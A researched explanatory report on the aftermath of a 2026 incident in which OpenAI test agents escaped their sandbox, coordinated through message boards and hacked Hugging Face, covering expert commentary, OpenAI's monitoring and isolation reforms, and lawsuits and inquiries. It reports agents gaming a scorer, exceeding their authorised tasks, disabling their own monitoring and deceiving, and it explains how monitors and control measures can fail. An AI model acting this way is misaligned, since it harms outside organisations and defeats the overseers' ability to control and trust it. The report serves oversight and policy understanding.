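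On 30 August, Cotra added an explanation of what another jump of this size could mean. She thought that within six months agents would probably be able to keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company without its knowledge, and that they might try to. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring while the company handed them more of its work. Governments and armies might also depend on such systems by then, which would give the agents a chance to take real power. Her six-month forecast, which runs until the end of February 2027, covers only the hidden copies and not the takeover.

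This scenario has some support from 19 July, when agents in a separate test took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure using tools that earlier agents had left behind. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* includes this episode in its account of how people are losing control of AI agents.

Nobody can measure the distance to a takeover, so Cotra's estimate is best understood as the impression of someone who had studied the agents' messages closely. It gives a direction and a sense of urgency, but the second half of the distance may be much harder than the first. The July agents were trying to pass a test. They wrote openly about their plans, rarely tried to hide from people and stopped when their runs ended. Cotra accepts that they made little effort at secrecy, but thinks they could have hidden more if they had been trying to fool human investigators. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya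 Cotra*, she said this might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get".

### Redwood Research and Scott Alexander on misalignment

Redwood Research emphasizes what the agents did to the test more than the break-in. In a summary of the investigation by METR and Redwood, Ryan Greenblatt stresses that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get it past the scorer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Clark quotes, likewise calls the attack on Hugging Face "one rather extreme branch of this larger scheme".

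Greenblatt was already worried before the incident. The reading list for a Redwood Research podcast includes a post he wrote in April, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. A sceptic could answer that the universal cheat exploited a badly protected formula, and that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. This is a good reason not to exaggerate their skill, but it doesn't justify dismissing their intentions, because they kept trying for days.

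Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concedes to those who were less alarmed that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, that OpenAI had removed some safeguards, and that a better test environment might have held. He also answers the objection that the AI was only doing what OpenAI had told it to do. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible destroys the world to do so. That AI is also following its orders, and Alexander argues that misalignment was always likely to look like this. Training on long tasks teaches a model to succeed, and it may then pursue success in ways its developers never wanted.

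Alexander wrote this before METR published its findings, which change the argument. The agents often acknowledged that they were going beyond their orders, so they were not simply following them. This makes the case more serious than the one he described. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others, which a simple drive to succeed at one's own task does not explain.

Alexander also raises a useful objection to the word "rogue", citing Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and one that has left its developer's servers and is trying to evade human control. The July agents ran programs on other companies' machines, but OpenAI could still stop them by ending their runs. By Hammond's definition they were misbehaving, although on a very large scale.

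### A security failure, or a test with the safeguards off

Other commentators attribute the incident mainly to carelessness. Observational Epidemiology's *Carl Brown explains why being an AI developer is the best job* summarises Brown's view that OpenAI made "a bunch of rookie mistakes" with its sandbox and that Hugging Face did about as badly. Brown also suspects that AI companies can turn every failure into advertising for the power of their models.

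Ordinary precautions would have prevented much of the damage, just as an attentive maintainer stopped the malicious code in AISI's case. The suspicion about advertising is also reasonable, but Hugging Face and METR have supplied evidence of their own. Poor security explains how the agents got in, but not why they tried to.

Another reason for calm is that the models were tested with safeguards missing. AISI notes that the public cannot buy the models in the configurations it tested, and that it has no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Epoch AI believes that the strongest models have so far mostly helped security because access to them is restricted, and defenders have used them to find and fix many serious flaws.

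However, AI companies and their testers regularly run models without these filters. AISI concludes that agents working inside these organisations can cause harm even if no customer misuses a public product. The filters were designed mainly to stop people from misusing a model, so their absence does not explain why a model would choose its own target.

Willison looks for the cause earlier, in training. He suspects it matters most that the first incidents, in May, happened while OpenAI was training a model and rewarding it for results that a program could check. If he is right, a model can become dangerous before anyone has tested it, and safeguards added at release come too late. His explanation fits the events of May better than those of July, when OpenAI was testing models it had already trained.

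Restricting access may not give lasting protection, either. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Users can permanently remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Epoch AI cautioned that Sol and the Mythos models were such a large advance that the usual delay might not apply to them.

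### Was it the first case of its kind?

OpenAI describes the intrusion as the first known attack by a collective of agents acting without authorisation. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, more broadly calls it the first cyberattack "conceived, designed, and executed by AI". She adds that AI developers had long expected such an incident and still do not know how to prevent one.

Several earlier cases had some of the same features. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Claude Mythos broke out to the internet during a test and posted details of its method on obscure public websites. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had left its sandbox and proposed a change to a public programming project, according to Redwood Research. AISI describes a model that ran code on an outside service in a failed attempt to get into the institute's own testing systems. None of these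 accounts mentions a group of agents working together.

The best counterexample to OpenAI's claim comes from its own records. On 26 June, agents that were sharing methods on a message board took over the company's package server without permission. This was already a collective attack, though on OpenAI itself. The company treats it as part of the same chain of events, so its claim holds if the incident began in the spring. If the incident began with the July tests, the claim holds only for attacks on another organisation.

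An earlier case could still come to light, since OpenAI found two other critical incidents only months after they happened. A later case followed within two weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. In AISI's exercise, an agent left public messages on the programming site GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left for them.

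## What OpenAI changed

In July, OpenAI took emergency measures to stop the tests and close the routes the agents had used. The lasting changes came in August. On the 18th, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On the 26th, it published a four-part plan in its technical report.

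According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns. The attack was one reason, and OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was another. On 7 August, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that defines this level, already required safeguards during the development of such a model, so the company would have had to introduce some of the new measures even without the attack. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although its summary of 26 August presents them as a response to both the attack and Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also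 plans to rewrite the policy, most of which dates from 2023.

### Stricter isolation

The security part of the plan is meant to close indirect routes to the internet, like the one through the package server. Research systems may connect only to a short list of approved destinations, and technical controls bar high-risk runs from reaching the internet through another service. Risky code must run in its own virtual machine. Separate network controls surround the sandbox and the whole cluster, so a single unknown flaw should no longer be enough for a model to get out.

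Other measures respond to the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. New controls should stop a hijacked service from changing its network limits, and extra sensors look for programs that gain rights they should not have. OpenAI is also adding decoys to its research systems, as Lee had advised other companies to do after the attack on Hugging Face.

The plan left one possible weak point, a service that supplies stored web content. High-risk runs could still use it, and other runs could get permission to fetch live pages through it. WebCache, a service of this kind, had failed to contain agents in May. The service now falls under the new controls, but it is still a shared system connected to the outside.

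These measures slowed OpenAI's research. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever those models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume, and gave priority to safety and alignment research. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra runs were still waiting.

### Monitoring during training and testing

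OpenAI's automated monitors had not covered the ExploitGym tests. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The requirement also covers all use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI calls this chain-of-thought monitoring, but the system examines more than the model's written reasoning. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning, its actions and the order of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it covers.

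OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system flags something. The most serious alerts, such as those about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

This rule could have made a large difference on 19 July, when responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. If staff had treated the alert as one of the most serious, they would have had to pause the test within half an hour, more than two hours before agents were reading the 956 stored secrets. However, fast agents can do a lot in an hour. In June, they took only about 20 minutes to get from a first administrator token to two accounts of their own.

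The rule also depends on staff responding to the page. In August, OpenAI was still working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

### Alignment training and thresholds

The third part of the plan is meant to discourage models from cheating and from endlessly attempting impossible tasks. OpenAI is making wider use of automated graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. An agent can earn a reward for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The agent that could not open its Google Drive documents in May could have scored well under such a grader by reporting the problem.

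OpenAI is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, such as the "GO" from another agent that one agent took as permission to attack Hugging Face. Further training is meant to keep models within their original task even after they find exposed credentials or encounter persuasive agents.

OpenAI will intervene when misbehaviour during a training run reaches set thresholds of severity. Depending on the severity, it will contain the model immediately, correct the problem during the run or do so before the next one. Such thresholds could have forced OpenAI to respond earlier to the rise in cheating during the research model's training, which it measured only after the attack. The technical report doesn't give the threshold values, so outsiders cannot judge how much misbehaviour would stop a run.

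OpenAI also promises to run alignment tests on models it never intends to release, including those it uses to train other models. The research model that led the attack was an internal model of this kind.

### One procedure for incidents

The fourth part of the plan addresses the failure to pass on the warnings of May and June. It adds a protocol for misaligned behaviour to the company's existing procedure for safety incidents. The protocol will list the kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a security boundary or unauthorised coordination between runs. Under it, on-call staff would have had to escalate the message board they identified on 27 June, even without the port sweep.

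It will also specify which teams must take part and who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify other companies or approve a restart. OpenAI describes most of this as work it plans to do.

The technical report uses the heading "Changes made" both for work OpenAI had finished and for tools it was still developing. The table separates the two as of 26 August.

| Part of the plan | In force | Still in development or only promised |
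|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Virtual machines for risky code; removal of the package server from the affected research environment; tighter network controls | Continuous test attacks by OpenAI's own models; a company-wide tool for stopping tests |
| Monitoring | Compulsory monitoring of training and testing with tools for models at Sol's level or above; paging of staff | Monitoring of every model connected to tools; automatic shutdown if staff do not respond |
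| Alignment training | Wider use of existing methods | Further training environments for long tasks and untrusted messages |
| Incident procedure | The 30-minute rule for serious alerts | Severity levels; named teams; rules on who decides |

### Would these safeguards have stopped the attack?

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning of the break-in. It bases this on retrospective tests, which run the monitors on past activity. OpenAI had already improved the monitors with the incident in mind, so the tests show that they can recognise an attack it had studied, but are weaker evidence that they would detect a new kind of attack.

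A trial of the monitors would use attacks their developers had not seen, and would count false alarms as well as missed attacks. OpenAI's August publications give no false-alarm rate. If one run in every thousand set off a false alarm, a test with 20,000 agents would produce 20 of them. If each one paged staff, they might start to dismiss real alerts.

The claim also concerns only the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents had reached the internet three days earlier and hijacked the application at Modal two days earlier, so an alarm "more than a day" before the break-in could have come after both.

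OpenAI also claims that its product settings can cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The comparison with the usual research prompt is better evidence than a replay, because the model could react to the different instructions. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not say how many runs they included. It attributes the result to the Codex settings in one part of its report and to the ChatGPT settings in another. Its phrase "can drop" may also describe the best result rather than the average.

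Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough in a test as large as July's, because a single agent could still find a way out and tell the others. In a later OpenAI test, which may not have used the same baseline, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs. A hundredth of that rate is 0.56%, or about 22 of the more than 4,000 agents that probably had an unsolved task in July.

OpenAI also ran automatic review on records of some of the July runs. It reports that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. An attack requires many steps, so a reviewer that catches most of those steps would probably stop many attempts. But testing on records cannot show how an agent would react to the reviewer's objections. It might rephrase the command, look for another route or try to disable the review. OpenAI does not say how many records it tested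 or how it chose them.

On 1 September, OpenAI made a stronger claim in *Path to Astra* (2026), that it believed its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident". This is probably true, but partly for the trivial reason that the classifiers would have stopped most of the ExploitGym test before it began. OpenAI will still need to test models with the classifiers off, so it matters more which other protections it can leave on.

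The same publication describes a better test of whether a model's behaviour has improved. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added honeypots, which are tempting targets that a model could attack instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also solved some of the tasks legitimately. In a separate test of how the model responds when the automatic reviewer rejects an action, Astra never tried to get around the rejection.

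These tests measured a model's behaviour in new runs, so they avoid the main weakness of a replay. However, OpenAI designed the honeypots around an incident it had already studied, and a model that passes them may still behave badly elsewhere, as Astra's supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations showed.

### What OpenAI has carried out since August

Before the full plan came out, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, welcomed the pause and the spending on safeguards, and thought they would be more than just talk if OpenAI kept its word. He also doubted that OpenAI could solve the underlying problem while treating it as practical engineering. The evidence since then is stronger on whether OpenAI kept its word than on whether the measures are sufficient.

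OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, two days after publishing the plan, and said it had put the new requirements in place first. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, it reported that it had built offline environments for training and testing and used its strongest models to attack them. The findings were about escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, all of which had been problems in July. This is a harder test than a replay because the attacking models could look for weaknesses nobody had anticipated.

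By 18 November, OpenAI had also dealt with part of the shutdown problem. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that day, covers safeguards from training to release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. When someone orders a halt to research runs, the models stop producing output within 35 seconds. The automatic stop matters more because it doesn't depend on a person's decision.

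The monitoring programme has a more mixed record. On 29 October, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. This partly provides the trial that was missing in August. On 20 October, however, OpenAI had described two recent cases in which its agents weakened safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

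Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had also found a substantial decline in how much Astra's chain of thought could reveal about possible misbehaviour. The July agents wrote openly about their plans, which made them unusually easy to monitor. The detectors that inspect internal activity don't rely on what a model writes, but the later stages of the system partly do, so OpenAI's estimate of more than a day's warning may be too optimistic for newer models.

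### Later disclosures and release decisions

OpenAI's plan of August said little about when the company would tell the public about misbehaving agents. Outside researchers soon found a case from May in which OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, the German wiki that they had used to exchange messages. OpenAI had known about the case for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", but conceded that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosure. Days later, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported further cases that researchers had found.

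OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, Forlini reported that month. Most dated from May or June, so they provide little evidence about whether the August safeguards work. The cases show that the attack on Hugging Face was one of many incidents, though it is the most serious that OpenAI has described.

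On 28 September, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The long-term goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI published early guidelines but was still writing the framework.

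Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

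This decision supports OpenAI's statement that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It also shows that the first Astra's good results did not carry over automatically to the next version. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

OpenAI still makes these decisions itself. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations. A board committee oversees the process.

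## How governments, courts and other companies responded

OpenAI chose its August reforms itself. By early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly penalised the company for the attack or ordered it to change its tests, but several official inquiries and two lawsuits were under way.

| Date (2026) | Who acted | Action | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Van Hollen | Demanded answers, documents and access for federal agencies | No known findings |
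| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit | Sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law | No known ruling |
| October | European Commission | Questioned OpenAI and Anthropic | Assessing the replies |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition | No known ruling |

### A reporting law that did not apply

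California, where OpenAI is based, has a safety law, SB 53, for the most advanced AI models. It lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about risks, including reports of certain serious incidents. The state said the attack did not meet the threshold for such a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

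The law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether agents that altered their records to fool a scorer meet that condition.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, which Newsom vetoed. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also links the request to the attack in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

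The gap may matter outside California, because New York and Illinois have modelled similar frameworks on SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report mentions models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases, but it doesn't name the Hugging Face attack.

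### Questions from Washington

Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI, but no result of any criminal investigation is publicly known.

Senator Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee that oversees disaster management, opened an investigation on 10 September. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he called the company's handling of the test "reckless" because it had not acted more drastically once researchers knew that agents were out of control. He also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report. He set a deadline of 1 October for answers to 16 questions and asked for documents on the company's internal policies (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*).

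The charge of recklessness fits the 27 June decision to let the test continue, but is less apt for OpenAI's conduct in late July, because the company began stopping the test within hours of the alert on 19 July.

The same day, Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models, citing the attack as a reason. In its response to both senators, quoted in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a warning about more capable AI and pointed to the report it had already published.

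The attack was only one of the senators' concerns. An Anthropic researcher had just publicly resigned over the industry's approach to safety, and Hawley's letter cited three others who saw a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that week to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set rules. The bill is weak evidence of the attack's influence, because in the remarks ABC News quotes, Sanders refers to AI leaders' own admissions and does not mention Hugging Face.

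METR has also testified to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). In the July tests, OpenAI had no such monitoring and had shortened the instructions.

### Who is liable for an attack that nobody ordered

Computer crime laws usually depend on what the accused knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In its post-mortem of 27 July, the Cloud Security Alliance listed liability and legal discovery (in which each side in a lawsuit has to hand over evidence) among the unresolved questions.

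Two months later, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), with the law firm Gerstein Harrow, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under a state law against accessing a computer, or causing someone else to access it, "knowingly and without permission". LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant", a legal term that includes viruses. It is asking the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

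LASST relies on a California law to counter a possible defence that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking. The law, which took effect on 1 January, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains this argument, and *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's summary of it: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

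The law removes one defence but does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST argues that the company knew its agents were out of control before the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June support part of this claim.

No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI knew in July that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. LASST's case is much stronger if it only has to show that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, not that OpenAI knew about this particular break-in.

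LASST may also have to show that it is entitled to sue. The rule about autonomous AI, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, applies to harm "to the plaintiff", but the computers belonged to Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### California's lawsuit

The state's case avoids some of these difficulties. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation in the same court. He accuses them of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community or a large number of people share. He also alleges unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim requires him to prove that OpenAI knew about the break-in as it happened, but he has to persuade the court that unsafe AI testing can be a public nuisance.

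In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies". He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI blames a rare combination of events.

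Bonta's argument is stronger on the escape, since agents had already got out in May. It would have been harder to predict that about 700 of them would attack another company together, but OpenAI could have seen that its isolation was failing without predicting that attack.

The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. The lack of monitoring in the July tests supports this allegation. Another allegation leaves out that OpenAI's own alert led it to stop the test a day before Hugging Face told it about the attack. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

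Much of the complaint concerns other incidents, because the state wants to show a continuing danger. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These counts do not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

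Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems. According to California, some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. The state's complaint also covers earlier cases at RubyGems, a public collection of software packages, and at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

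Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. He says the company responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

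The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). It could be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for each user OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

The most important request in California's suit is for an order to change how OpenAI operates. Attorney General Bonta's office argues in its announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". If the state wins such an order, a court would have a say in testing decisions that OpenAI now makes alone.

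Another California suit has a much weaker connection to the attack. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a San Francisco court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on the law against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings about the technology.

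### The European Union and the research exemption

On 2 August, about three weeks after the attack, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

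Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that day that the office had asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Five days earlier, she had told a scientific panel that the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

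Virkkunen did not name either company in her speech. The link to the summer's incidents comes from Euronews and later from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, though the subject of the questions makes it plausible. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as saying the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act.

It is less certain that the Act applies, because it exempts research and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' internal tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

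The exemption may fit OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release, better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on general sale when agents entered Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI would have more difficulty describing Sol as still in development, although it was running Sol in a special test configuration.

On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The decision could slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. It can fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales if it finds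 that the company broke the Act.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia's complaint is about an earlier incident. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the break-in until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

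The case has since become part of the American proceedings. Stanciuc reports that Bonta's complaint covers data that agents took from Australian government websites. Bonta also refers to attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", which probably include the Medicare portal.

The delay is a serious problem even if little harm resulted. Hugging Face detected its intruder and could replace the stolen credentials within days. A victim that doesn't notice a breach depends on the AI company to find and report it, which took about three months in this case.

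### Similar incidents and the call for independent investigations

OpenAI's point that other developers face the same problem is partly right. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. AISI's agents, most of them running on an Anthropic model, also acted against real people and organisations in late July. Neither case is known to have involved hundreds of agents working together. Still, the two cases make it less likely that OpenAI was uniquely careless, and they strengthen the argument for rules that apply to every developer.

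METR responded to the attack by asking AI companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, one part of a full investigation would establish what the agents did, how their reasoning changed and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. The other part would look for the causes in training and check whether the company's planned remedies would address them.

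For the second part, METR wants outsiders to be able to interview staff. It also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers leave out parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that a narrower inquiry, like its own investigation at OpenAI, could establish basic facts sooner.

The Cloud Security Alliance advises organisations that use agents to treat each one as a "privileged insider", like an employee with valuable access whose rights need clear limits. This advice fits the OpenAI case, where the agents began inside the company's network with permission to use the package server. The Alliance also describes signs that an attacker may be an AI, such as many actions at once, repeated steps and routes that a human would be unlikely to take. Its voluntary guidance includes actions for the first week, month and quarter.

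### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI named its models as the attackers, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Apart from the timing, there is little evidence that the attack prompted the letter. The signatories' request concerned the speed at which AI systems develop further AI, not the security of hacking tests. Organisers may also have needed more than a week to draft the letter and collect so many signatures. The attack could still have persuaded some employees to sign.

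The evidence that the breach influenced OpenAI itself is stronger. Solender and Curi write that it led the company to rally the industry to warn about cyberattacks that use AI.
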